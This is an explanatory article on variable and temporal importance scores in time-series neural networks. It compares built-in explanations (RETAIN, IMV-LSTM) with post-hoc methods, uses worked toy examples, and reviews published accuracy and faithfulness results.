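# Neural networks that learn variable and time-step importance during training, compared with explanations computed afterwards

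## Variable importance, temporal importance and two ways to obtain them

A multivariate time series records several quantities over the same period, such as hourly weather readings or a patient's lab results. Neural networks use these records to make forecasts and diagnoses, and people who rely on the predictions often want to know which quantities and times a prediction depended on. Importance scores express this dependence as numbers. Some networks produce the scores while computing a prediction, while others need a separate procedure to compute them after training.

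Such scores are in demand because deep networks have been so successful. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) observes that these networks now dominate time series benchmarks, but that the difficulty of seeing how they reach an output limits their use in fields like finance and healthcare.

*Exploring Interpretable LSTM Neural Networks over Multi-Variable Data* (Guo, Lin and Antulov-Fantulin, 2019) includes a typical case, forecasting the concentration of fine particles (PM2.5) in Beijing's air from hourly records. The series to forecast, PM2.5, is the target, and the seven weather series that accompany it, including air pressure, wind speed and hours of rain, are the exogenous variables. The network receives the last ten hours of all eight series, eighty numbers in all, and outputs the PM2.5 level an hour ahead.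 Importance scores divide the credit for that forecast among the eighty inputs.

### Recurrent networks and attention

A recurrent neural network reads the window one time step at a time. It keeps a hidden state, a vector that summarises what it has read so far, and at each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the new readings. In the simplest version,

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b).

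Here xₜ holds the readings of all the variables at step t, and training determines the weights W and U and the offsets b. Tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. After the last step, a final layer turns the hidden state into a forecast.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) retains information for longer than a simple recurrent network by adding a second vector, the memory cell, and three gates. The gates are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network recomputes at every step. The forget gate multiplies the old contents of the cell, the input gate multiplies the new content before it is added, and the output gate controls how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. If the forget gate stays close to 1, information from the first step can remain in the cell until the end of a long window.

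Importance scores are hard to recover from a recurrent network's hidden state because the product U xₜ gives every entry a weighted sum over all the variables. Suppose one entry receives pressure plus wind speed, and the sum is 2. One cannot tell from the hidden state whether pressure contributed 2 and wind speed 0, or the reverse, and at the next step W mixes the result again. Guo and colleagues write that recurrent networks "blindly blend the information of all variables", and they consider it intractable to separate the variables again by inspecting the hidden states. Other architectures have a similar problem. De Felice and colleagues describe a template that also covers convolutional networks and transformers, in which an encoder turns observations into internal vectors, a second module carries these forward in time, and a decoder produces the output. They argue that the internal vectors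 do not in general correspond to anything a domain expert would recognise.

Attention looks like a way in. It comes from machine translation, where *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) introduced it so that a network would not have to squeeze a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length. The network keeps all its hidden states, computes a score sₜ for each, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the weighted hidden states:

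αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ),  g = Σₜ αₜ hₜ.

Three hidden states with scores 0, 0 and 1 receive the weights 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The component that computes the scores is trained with the rest of the network, so nobody has to supply the weights.

The 0.58 is the weight on the third hidden state, which does not necessarily mean that the third time step contributed 58 per cent. As Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, the weighted sum is readable, but its terms are hidden states, and the recurrent network that produces them can mix information between positions or move it from one to another. Most of the information in the third hidden state may come from the first time step.

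### Which variable, and when

Variable importance is how much each series matters to the prediction, and temporal importance is how much each past time step matters. Guo and colleagues seek the finer variable-wise temporal importance, which gives each variable its own profile over time. They represent variable importance as a vector with one entry per variable, and each variable's temporal importance as a vector with one entry per time step. The entries in each vector are non-negative and sum to one. In their Beijing results, the most recent hours matter most for wind speed and snow, whereas past values of PM2.5 itself matter over about five hours.

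A toy model makes it clear why the finer quantity is necessary. It has two variables and three time steps:

y = 2·(variable 1 at step 3) + 1·(variable 2 at step 1).

Let all six inputs equal 1, so that y = 3. The true contributions are plain from the formula, and as shares of the output they are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total by variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
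| Variable 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total by step | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

A user who sees only the totals knows that the variables receive 2/3 and 1/3 of the credit, and the time steps 1/3, 0 and 2/3. A different model, which adds variable 1 at step 1, variable 1 at step 3 and variable 2 at step 3, has the same totals. Yet variable 2 matters only at step 1 in the first model and only at step 3 in the second. Multiplying the two sets of totals does not distinguish the models either. It would assign 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 of the credit to variable 1 at step 1, an input that the first model ignores.

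A profile for each variable removes the ambiguity, which is why the two kinds of importance are learned jointly. In the first model, variable 1 has the profile (0, 0, 1) and variable 2 has (1, 0, 0), and multiplying each profile by its variable's importance gives back the body of the table. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) provides experimental support for the concern. It compared explanation methods across several kinds of network on synthetic series and found that they generally failed to identify the important variables over time, mainly because they didn't separate the importance of time steps from that of variables. Scoring the time steps first, and then the variables within each step, improved the results substantially.

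The table is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction. If variable 1 at step 3 changes from 1 to 0, the output falls to 1, all of it now due to variable 2, although the model is the same. Global importance describes a whole dataset and is usually computed by averaging local scores. With averaging, a variable that decides the forecast on a few stormy days but is irrelevant otherwise ranks near the bottom. *INSIGHTS* (2026) argues that experts need a global explanation to show the model across different regimes, typical cases and critical events, and proposes a small, well-chosen set of segments for inspection.

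### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

A built-in explanation, also called intrinsic, native or ante-hoc, consists of scores that the network produces as part of computing its prediction. Madsen and colleagues define the approach as restricting the model's architecture so that its structure provides an explanation. Linear regression is the classic example, because its coefficients are both the model and the explanation. In a neural network, the restriction usually covers only a part, such as an attention layer, and the rest remains a black box.

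A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training, so the network itself can be a standard one designed only for accuracy. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else one can learn from the model, and cautioned that the distinction is not absolute.

Most post-hoc methods for time series belong to a few families. Gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to each input and treat an input as important if a small change in it causes a large change in the output. Occlusion replaces one input, or a block of inputs, with a neutral value and measures how much the output changes. Shapley methods average the change in the output when an input is added to each possible combination of the other inputs.

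On the toy model, with 0 as the neutral value, all three give 2 to variable 1 at step 3, 1 to variable 2 at step 1, and nothing to the other four inputs. The agreement is a product of the model's simplicity. Replace the first term by a product, so that

y = 2·(variable 1 at step 3)·(variable 2 at step 3) + 1·(variable 2 at step 1),

and leave all inputs at 1. The gradient and occlusion scores for the three active inputs are now 2, 2 and 1. The Shapley scores are 1, 1 and 1, because the two factors share the credit for a term that neither can produce alone. None of these answers is a miscalculation. The methods attach different meanings to the word "importance", and with interacting inputs the meanings come apart.

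### Faithfulness, plausibility and deletion tests

An explanation can be good in two separate senses, whether it is learned during training or computed afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge trusts a false account of the model's reasoning, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider possibly the worst case.

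A plausible ranking is easy to confuse with one that reflects what the network's forecasts depend on. Guo and colleagues point out that the variables their network ranks highly for Beijing agree with an earlier study of the city's air. This agreement is evidence that the ranking is plausible, but a network could produce the same ranking while its forecasts depended on something else.

Researchers cannot directly observe which inputs a network used, so they test an explanation's faithfulness by deleting inputs. The standard measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text classifiers in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability of the model's chosen class when one deletes the words that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is the fall when one keeps only those words.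 A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency (despite the name, a lower sufficiency score is better).

A forecast has no class probability. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, therefore measure how far the forecast shifts, and divide by the shift that results from deleting everything. In the original toy model, let deletion mean setting an input to 0:

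- Deleting everything moves the output from 3 to 0, a shift of 3.
- Deleting the top input, variable 1 at step 3, moves it from 3 to 1. Comprehensiveness is 2/3, or 0.67.
- Keeping only that input gives an output of 2, a shift of 1. Sufficiency is 1/3, or 0.33.

An explanation that wrongly ranked variable 1 at step 1 highest would get a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Zheng and colleagues subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness, which gives 0.33 for the correct ranking and −1 for the wrong one. The correct ranking falls well short of the maximum of 1 because the test allowed only one input and the model uses two. If the test allowed two inputs, it would score 1. So the score depends on how the model's reliance is spread across inputs, as well as on the quality of the explanation.

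In the results of DeYoung and colleagues, the more plausible explanation was the less faithful one. For the same network on movie reviews, they compared attention weights with LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. Attention weights matched the passages that people had marked better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest changed the prediction more than deleting those that attention ranked highest (comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129).

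Deletion tests also have weaknesses, including the choice of replacement value. Zero is an absurd reading in a series of air pressures, and *ConceptTS* (2026), a paper on interpretable forecasting, warns that masking can create inputs unlike any in the training data. The network's output may then change more because the input is strange than because information is missing. Zheng and colleagues substitute the value that the model treats as normal, such as the usual seasonal level or the average of the window. This is more sensible, but no replacement value is safe in every case. In the toy model, the average of the window is 1, so substituting it would change nothing and the score would be 0 divided by 0.

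Interactions cause a deeper problem. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, tests of this kind assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is not true in the toy model with the product term. There, an explanation that names variable 1 at step 3 has better comprehensiveness than one that names variable 2 at step 1 (0.67 against 0.33), but worse sufficiency (1 against 0.67), because variable 1 at step 3 produces nothing without its partner. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals can occur between comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and between each of them and a third common measure. They conclude that the choice of measure needs to be justified by the particular use. Correlated variables cause a similar problem. If two sensors carry the same signal and the network can work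 with either, deleting one changes nothing, so the test marks it as irrelevant even though the network was using it.

### The question about built-in scores

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for models with built-in explanations because, in her view, these explanations are more faithful than explanations of a black box. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it, and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones.

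A built-in score can be part of the computation that produced a prediction and still misrepresent what the prediction depended on. In the original toy model, for example, a recurrent network with attention could compute y by carrying the first value of variable 2 forward in its hidden state and putting all its attention on the last step. The network would multiply its hidden states by attention weights of (0, 0, 1), but the true temporal importance is (1/3, 0, 2/3).

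## RETAIN: weighting hospital visits and the codes within them

Attention weights on a recurrent network's hidden states can mislead because each hidden state may hold information from several time steps. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016), short for "reverse time attention", avoids this problem by using recurrent networks only to compute the weights. The weights multiply vectors that each come directly from a single hospital visit, so each visit's vector contains no information from other visits.

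RETAIN is meant for health records, in which each patient has a sequence of visits and each visit is a list of codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. Choi and colleagues sorted the codes into 615 groups and represented each visit as 615 zeros and ones, with a one for every group that occurs in it. The average visit has about three codes. A doctor should be able to see from the explanation which visits, and which codes within them, raised or lowered a predicted risk.

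### Five steps from record to risk

In the formulas below, j numbers the visits and k numbers the codes.

1. **Embedding.** A matrix turns the zeros and ones of each visit into a shorter vector, vⱼ = W_emb xⱼ, which has 128 entries in the main experiment. Every code has its own column in the matrix, and vⱼ is the sum of the columns for the codes present.
2. **Visit weights.** A recurrent network reads the embeddings from the last visit back to the first and computes a score for each. The formula used in ordinary attention, called softmax, converts the scores into weights αⱼ.
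3. **Variable weights.** A second recurrent network, also running backwards, produces a vector βⱼ for each visit. It has one entry for each entry of the embedding, and each passes through tanh.
4. **Weighted sum.** The network multiplies each embedding by its weights and adds up the results: c = Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ), where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.
5. **Output.** A last linear layer computes a score z = Wc + b. For a single disease, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z into a probability. For several competing outcomes there is one score each, and a softmax converts them together.

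The name "variable weights" is slightly imprecise, since β weights the entries of the embedding rather than the codes themselves. A code's weight comes from multiplying β elementwise by that code's column of W_emb. Unlike α, β can have negative entries, so a visit with a large α may lower the predicted risk.

Choi and colleagues give two reasons for running the recurrent networks backwards. First, doctors tend to start with a patient's latest visits and work backwards, and the network is meant to imitate them. Second, a network reading forwards would give the first visit the same score and the same β at every later prediction, whatever had happened since. It would also have to produce ever larger scores along the sequence, because recent visits tend to deserve more weight, and Choi and colleagues consider this unstable for long records.

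### The contribution of each code

The explanation follows from writing out the last two steps:

z = W Σⱼ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ) + b.

Since vⱼ is the sum of the columns W_emb[:,k], each multiplied by its input xⱼₖ, this becomes

z = Σⱼ Σₖ αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) xⱼₖ + b.

Each term now belongs to one code at one visit, and Choi and colleagues call it that code's contribution. The contributions and the constant b add up to z exactly because, once the network has computed its weights, it calculates z from the inputs using only multiplication and addition, with no tanh or other nonlinear function.

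A small example has two visits, three codes and embeddings with two entries. Let W = (1, 1) and b = 0.

| Visit | Code | α | β | Code's column | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.7 | (0.8, 0.2) | (1, 0.5) | 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.63 |
| 2 | B | 0.3 | (0.5, 1) | (2, 0.5) | 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.45 |
| 2 | C | 0.3 | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.3 × (0.5 + 0) = 0.15 |

The score is 1.23, which gives a risk of 0.77. Visit 1 has 70 per cent of the visit weight, α, but contributes only 51 per cent of the score, so α alone is a poor guide to how much a visit added.

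Contributions add up to the score before the sigmoid, not to the probability. A contribution of 0.5 raises a risk from 0.50 to 0.62, but from 0.95 only to 0.97. For inputs other than zeros and ones, the contribution also depends on where zero lies on the scale, because the formula includes the input value as a factor. In a series standardised to a mean of zero, an average reading always contributes nothing.

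### Accuracy on heart failure

Choi and colleagues tested whether RETAIN could predict a diagnosis of heart failure from the previous 18 months of visits, using records from Sutter Health, a large American health system. The data included 3,884 patients who received the diagnosis and 28,903 controls of similar age, sex and location. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random control (0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect).

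| Model | What it reads | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Counts of codes | 0.7900 |
| Feedforward network | Counts of codes | 0.8256 |
| Standard recurrent network | Sequence of visits | 0.8706 |
| Recurrent network with visit weights only | Sequence of visits | 0.8717 |
| RETAIN | Sequence of visits | 0.8705 |

The standard errors of the recurrent models are about 0.008, so the last three models perform about equally well. Logistic regression scored much lower, but it had only the counts, without the order of events. The feedforward network closed nearly half of the gap using the same counts, so RETAIN's advantage over logistic regression comes partly from richer input. The network in the fourth row, which has α but no β, did just as well as RETAIN, so the variable weights help explain predictions but do not improve accuracy. RETAIN took longer to train, needing about 30 passes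 through the data against 10 for the standard network, with passes of similar length.

*RetainVis* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2018) also found that RETAIN performed about as well as a standard recurrent network, this time on Korean insurance records. For heart failure, with 63,030 patients, RETAIN reached an AUC of 0.905 and the standard network 0.906. For cataract, the figures were 0.959 and 0.953. Their extension, RetainEX, reached 0.954 for heart failure and 0.975 for cataract. It adds the time between visits, which the basic RETAIN ignores, reads the record in both directions, and uses one embedding to compute the weights and another to compute the output. Kwon and colleagues credit much of the gain to the separate embeddings, but these were introduced together with reading in both directions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

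### One patient's record

To demonstrate the explanations, Choi and colleagues used a single heart failure patient from the test set. This patient had a series of skin problems and later developed an irregular heartbeat, heart valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries. The recent heart codes contributed most of the predicted risk of 0.2474, and the skin codes contributed almost nothing.

Choi and colleagues then reversed the order of the visits, so that the heart problems came first, and the predicted risk fell to 9.0 per cent. When they instead added two kinds of heart medication to the original record, the risk fell to 21.65 per cent, and the medications had negative contributions.

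The reversal is good evidence that the network uses the order of events, which a model of code counts cannot do. But the reversal tests only the network's predictions, and a standard recurrent network could pass the same test. The contributions agree with medical common sense, which shows only that they are plausible for one patient. Choi and colleagues also take the medication result to suggest that proper treatment can reduce a patient's risk. But the network learned from records of which patients received which treatments, so its response to an added drug is not evidence of what the drug would do.

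### Contributions with fixed weights

Adding the medications also lowered the contributions of the valve disease and the irregular heartbeat at the last visit, although those codes had not changed. The recurrent networks computed different weights because their input was different. A code therefore influences the score directly through its own term and indirectly through the weights on everything else, and the contribution formula includes only the direct part. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this when they derive the formula, keeping α and β "fixed as the attention of doctors".

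The indirect part can be large enough to reverse the sign. In the small example, visit 1 has α = 0.7 and contributes 0.63 through its only code, A. Visit 2 has α = 0.3 and contributes 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6. With fixed weights, deleting code A would lower the score from 1.23 to 0.6, and the risk from 0.77 to 0.65. But suppose the network recomputes the visit weights as 0.2 and 0.8. The score is then 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 and the risk 0.83. A code with a positive contribution was holding the risk down. (The 2.0 does not change, because the backward networks read visit 2 before they reach visit 1.)

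This effect doesn't depend on specially chosen weights. Since the visit weights sum to one, the score is a weighted average of the visits' values, here 0.9 and 2.0, and visit 1 lowers that average even though its value is positive. Removing visit 1 gives visit 2 a weight of 1 and raises the score to 2.0. In general, removing the earliest visit raises the score whenever its value is below the average, whatever the sign of its contribution.

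The opposite failure can occur when a code's direct term is zero but the code still changes the risk by changing the weights on other visits. This can happen more easily in RetainEX, which uses one embedding of each code to compute the weights and another to compute the output, so the second can be zero while the first is not.

The decomposition is exact for a given record and the weights computed from it. It doesn't show what the risk would have been without a particular code, which a doctor is likely to ask. To find that out, one has to delete the code and run the network again. In the visual tool that Kwon and colleagues built around RetainEX, users can add or remove codes or change the dates of visits, and the network recomputes the weights, contributions and risk.

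The same tool lets users request a larger contribution from a code they consider important, then retrains the output embeddings to produce it. In a case study with a fictitious analyst, the score of a heart failure patient whom the model had missed rose from 0.076 to 0.600. The analyst had also deleted injuries from the patient's record and moved some visits closer together, so it's unclear which change raised the score. Once a user has adjusted a code's contribution this way, it is no longer evidence of what the original model relied on.

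### Forecasting blood glucose

RETAIN was designed for separate visits and yes-or-no outcomes. De Bois, El Yacoubi and Ammi (2020), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of Deep Models in Heathcare Through Attention*, adapted it to forecast a continuous value, the blood glucose of diabetic people half an hour ahead. The inputs were three hours of glucose readings, carbohydrate intake and insulin doses at five-minute steps. Because the adapted model has no final sigmoid, the contributions and the constant add up to the forecast itself, on the network's standardised scale.

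They found no benefit in running the recurrent networks backwards and concluded that reverse time is not essential to the design. They kept the name RETAIN only to credit the model's inventors.

The data came from twelve patients, six with type 2 diabetes and six with type 1. RETAIN's root mean squared error was 19.49 mg/dL in the first group and 20.29 in the second, compared with 19.27 and 19.68 for a standard LSTM and 18.51 and 19.27 for a convolutional network. Models built from many decision trees did worse, with errors of at least 21.4. The built-in explanation thus came with a small loss of accuracy in both groups, which was not visible in the heart failure experiments.

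De Bois and colleagues take the absolute value of each contribution and divide by the total, so that positive and negative contributions do not cancel when averaged over many forecasts. By this measure, carbohydrates and insulin mattered for about 40 minutes and glucose readings for about 60. When a patient ate or took insulin, the glucose reading at that moment contributed almost nothing, while readings from just before still mattered. This pattern would be hard to produce with visit weights alone, because α scales every variable at a time step equally.

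De Bois and colleagues conclude that the network does not use values more than an hour old. The contributions they calculated support only the weaker claim that old values add little directly to the prediction. The two recurrent networks read all three hours, so an old reading could still affect the weights on recent ones. Running the network again without the first two hours would show whether it does. De Bois and colleagues also note that their other models benefited from a longer history, and they suspect that RETAIN's nearly linear output prevents it from benefiting too. If they are right, the one-hour limit is a property of this network, and a patient can learn little from it about how long a meal affects glucose.

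### Checks by clinicians and against known answers

Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, asked clinicians to mark the variables in intensive-care records that were meaningful for predicting death. RETAIN identified 75 per cent of the variables they had marked and correctly passed over 68 per cent of the rest. The figures were 87 and 82 per cent for a version of RETAIN with random noise in its attention weights, which learns to add more noise where it is less certain. For one patient, the physician's main warning signs were mechanical ventilation and a sharp drop in consciousness, but RETAIN emphasized blood pressures within the normal range.

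This tests plausibility better than a single case study, but RETAIN's errors are ambiguous. Either the contributions misrepresent what the network used, or the network really did rely on normal blood pressures. Heo and colleagues also corrupted some variables with noise, so they knew the right answer in advance. With a cut-off on the attention weight, RETAIN identified 59 per cent of the noisy variables, and the uncertainty-aware version identified 86 per cent. These errors are also ambiguous, since a network can rely on noise.

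Doctors may not want a contribution score for every code, even if the scores are accurate. Two experts told Kwon and colleagues that these scores would be one more thing to check and could slow decisions. They preferred a tool that highlights a few visits worth discussing. Kwon and colleagues had not tested whether their own tool helped its users.

RETAIN's scores look less useful for continuous monitoring data. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) compared 14 methods on predictions of circulatory failure, with 231 variables recorded every five minutes for a week. RETAIN's scores changed smoothly over time, but they covered a narrow range and mostly became large only after the failure had begun, too late to show what led up to it. The comparison was by eye, on two patients. Yadav and Subbian also note that RETAIN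 was designed for distinct visits, not an uninterrupted stay in intensive care.

The most direct test uses simulated data. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, generated three series in which the label switches from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one of them. A good explanation ranks that spike above all other inputs. They scored the rankings with the same AUC measure, where 0.5 again means guessing. RETAIN got 0.249, worse than guessing, while the seven other methods all got at least 0.926. RETAIN's score also varied more between runs, with a spread of 0.168 against 0.02 or less for the others.

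In two harder simulations, a hidden state determines which series controls the label. RETAIN scored 0.510 and 0.521, and most other methods did little better. Only FIT, the method Tonekaboni and colleagues were proposing, scored much higher, at 0.798 and 0.720. The low scores are partly due to the answer key, which marks an input as important only at the moment the state changes, although the label depends on the active series at every step. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that attention and gradient methods often found the right series but marked it as important for as long as the state lasted, which is an error under this key. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) uses a later version of the experiment that treats a third of all inputs as important.

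RETAIN's poor result on the spike task is harder to explain away, because the answer key is not in dispute. But the key records how the data were generated, while RETAIN's contribution scores describe how the trained network makes its predictions. If the network had solved the task badly or in some other way, even a faithful explanation of it would not match the key.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also ran a deletion test on real intensive-care records, for which the truly important observations are unknown. They replaced each patient's 50 highest-ranked observations with the preceding measurements and recorded how far the AUC for predicting death fell. It fell by 0.032 with RETAIN's ranking, the smallest drop of the eight methods, and by 0.133 with FIT's. RETAIN had a clear advantage in speed, scoring a batch of 200 patients in under half a second, while FIT took almost six minutes.

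## IMV-LSTM: a separate memory for each variable

RETAIN uses recurrent networks only to compute weights, and its prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Guo and colleagues designed IMV-LSTM (Interpretable Multi-Variable LSTM) for data like the Beijing air records. It sends the inputs themselves through a recurrent network but gives each variable its own part of the hidden state. The network makes one forecast from each variable's part and then takes a weighted average of the forecasts. Variable importance comes from these weights, adjusted for how accurate each variable's forecast was.

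### One row per variable

In a standard LSTM, the hidden state is one vector for all variables. In IMV-LSTM it is a matrix with one row per variable, and each row holds 10 to 25 numbers. At every time step, the network computes new content for row n:

jₜⁿ = tanh(Wⁿ hₜ₋₁ⁿ + Uⁿ xₜⁿ + bⁿ).

The superscript n marks the variable. The new content for that variable depends only on its latest reading and on the same row one step earlier. This avoids the sum over all variables that makes an ordinary hidden state hard to interpret.

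Guo and colleagues offer two ways to compute the LSTM's gates. In IMV-Tensor, each row has its own gates, which depend only on that row and its variable. This amounts to running a set of small LSTMs in parallel that share no information until the network combines their forecasts. In IMV-Full, the gates depend on all the rows and all the new readings, as in a standard LSTM.

Keeping a separate row of hidden numbers for each variable reduces the number of parameters. By Guo and colleagues' formulas, a standard LSTM with 120 hidden numbers has 61,920 parameters for the eight Beijing variables. With the same 120 numbers split into eight rows of 15, IMV-Full has 48,480 parameters and IMV-Tensor has 8,160.

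The shared gates in IMV-Full undermine the separation, because they scale each variable's row by an amount that can depend on other variables. Suppose the new content of the pressure row is always 0.5, and its input gate is 0.9 in strong wind and 0.1 in calm weather. The row then receives 0.45 or 0.05, which reveals the wind and nothing about the pressure, so a forecast credited to pressure can depend on wind speed. *Multi-variable LSTM neural network for autoregressive exogenous model* (Guo and Lin, 2018) introduced an earlier version of the network with the same kind of gates. It presents a proof that each row encodes information only from its own variable, because the gates only scale what is already there, but the example shows that scaling can itself carry information. Only IMV-Tensor keeps the rows separate. *Comparison of Deep Learning Models for LAI Simulation and Interpretable Hydrothermal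 Coupling* applies that version to leaf growth on China's Loess Plateau.

### A forecast from each row

For variable n, the row has a hidden state hₜⁿ at each time step t in the window. The network applies attention within each row, using weights αₜⁿ to form the weighted sum gⁿ = Σₜ αₜⁿ hₜⁿ. It then joins gⁿ to the row's last hidden state, and this pair summarises the variable's history.

From each pair, a small network computes a mean μₙ and a standard deviation σₙ. Together they define a bell curve for the next value of the target, as forecast from variable n. A second small network, shared by all variables, scores the pairs, and a softmax converts these scores into variable weights wₙ. The final forecast is the weighted average of the means:

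ŷ = Σₙ wₙ μₙ.

Statisticians call this a mixture model. It treats each outcome as if it were generated by picking one variable at random, with probability wₙ for variable n, and then drawing a value from that variable's bell curve. The probability density of an outcome y is therefore p(y) = Σₙ wₙ pₙ(y), where pₙ(y) is the height of variable n's curve at y.

Guo and Lin tested this choice with a variant that merges the rows into one vector before forecasting. On the Beijing data, its root mean squared error (RMSE) was 25.94, compared with 24.79 for the mixture. Another variant, with a fully independent recurrent network for each variable, had an RMSE of 25.15.

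### How training produces the importance scores

Training should make the observed outcomes as probable as possible under the model, which means minimising the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y). Guo and colleagues do this with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting mixture models that alternates between two steps.

In the first step, the network's parameters stay fixed, and the procedure divides the credit for each observed outcome among the variables:

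qₙ = wₙ pₙ(y) / Σₖ wₖ pₖ(y).

This is the posterior probability of variable n, which is its weight once the outcome is known. The attention weight wₙ is the prior, because the network computes it before the outcome is known.

Take two variables, pressure and wind speed, with attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If both bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, a forecast that is exactly right has a likelihood of about 0.4, and one that misses by about 1.7 has a likelihood of 0.1. Suppose that the wind speed forecast was right and the pressure forecast missed:

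| | Attention weight | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Wind speed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

Wind speed had less attention but comes out as more important for this example.

In the second step, q stays fixed while the procedure lowers the loss, which for one example is

L = −Σₙ qₙ log pₙ(y) − Σₙ qₙ log wₙ − Σₙ qₙ log Iₙ.

Lowering the first term improves the forecasts made from the variables with high posterior weight. Lowering the second moves the attention weights towards the posterior. The third term contains I, the vector of global variable importance, whose entries, one per variable, sum to one.

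Guo and colleagues prove that L is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y), which training is meant to reduce. The first two terms exceed −log p(y) by the entropy of q, which measures how evenly q spreads the credit and cannot be negative. The third term cannot be negative either, because no entry of I is above 1. In the example, −log p(y) is 1.51 and the first two terms add up to 2.10. If I is (0.5, 0.5), the third term adds 0.69, for a total of 2.79.

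For fixed q, a simple formula gives the I that minimises the third term. It is the average of the posteriors over all M training examples:

I = (1/M) Σₘ qₘ.

Suppose a second example has the same attention weights but swapped likelihoods, so its posterior is (0.86, 0.14). The average posterior over the two examples is I = (0.56, 0.44).

Guo and colleagues say the third term encourages individual examples to follow the global pattern. In their procedure, however, the term cannot influence the network, because it contains only q and I, and q stays fixed while the network's parameters change. The importance vector is thus a running summary of training, and the network would learn the same forecasts without it.

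IMV-LSTM does not correct temporal importance this way. The temporal profile for variable n is the average of its attention weights αₜⁿ over the training examples. Guo and colleagues explain that a posterior for time steps would require another mixture nested inside the existing one, which they avoided to save computation.

Since q depends on the observed outcome, it can't be computed when the network makes a new forecast. A user who wants to know why tomorrow's forecast is high can see the attention weights, such as 0.6 for pressure, but not the posterior, which might be only 0.27 for pressure. The vector I is available, but it describes the training data as a whole and is the same for every forecast.

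### Forecast errors

Guo and colleagues tested the network on three main datasets:

- **PM2.5:** 41,700 windows of ten hours from the Beijing air records.
- **PLANT:** 20,842 windows of 20 steps from a solar power plant in Italy, with nine weather variables. The target is the plant's output.
- **SML:** readings taken every minute inside a house. The target is the temperature of a room, with 16 other series as inputs and windows of ten steps. The training set has only 3,200 time points.

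DUAL, one of the competing models, is a recurrent network that uses attention to weight first the input series and then the time steps. Elastic net is a form of linear regression. The table shows the average RMSE over five training runs.

| Model | PM2.5 | PLANT | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 26.31 | 168.22 | 0.018 |
| Boosted decision trees | 25.28 | 164.10 | 0.017 |
| DUAL | 25.31 | 163.29 | 0.019 |
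| RETAIN | 31.12 | 250.69 | 0.048 |
| IMV-Full | 24.47 | 157.32 | 0.015 |
| IMV-Tensor | 24.29 | 156.32 | 0.009 |

A random forest and two classical statistical models had larger errors than the boosted trees on all three datasets. IMV-Tensor's lead is clear for the solar plant and the room. For Beijing, its error is about one unit lower than those of the next best methods, whose standard errors are also about one unit, and only two units lower than that of linear regression.

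The comparison doesn't include a standard LSTM, so it can't show whether using separate rows reduces accuracy. Later experiments that include one give mixed results. In *DeLELSTM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) forecast Beijing's PM2.5 at each hour of the day from the hours before it. RETAIN had the lowest error at 24.91, followed by the standard LSTM at 26.57, IMV-Full at 28.47 and IMV-Tensor at 28.87. On hourly electricity consumption, both versions of IMV-LSTM beat RETAIN, and the standard LSTM came last, though its results varied enormously between runs.

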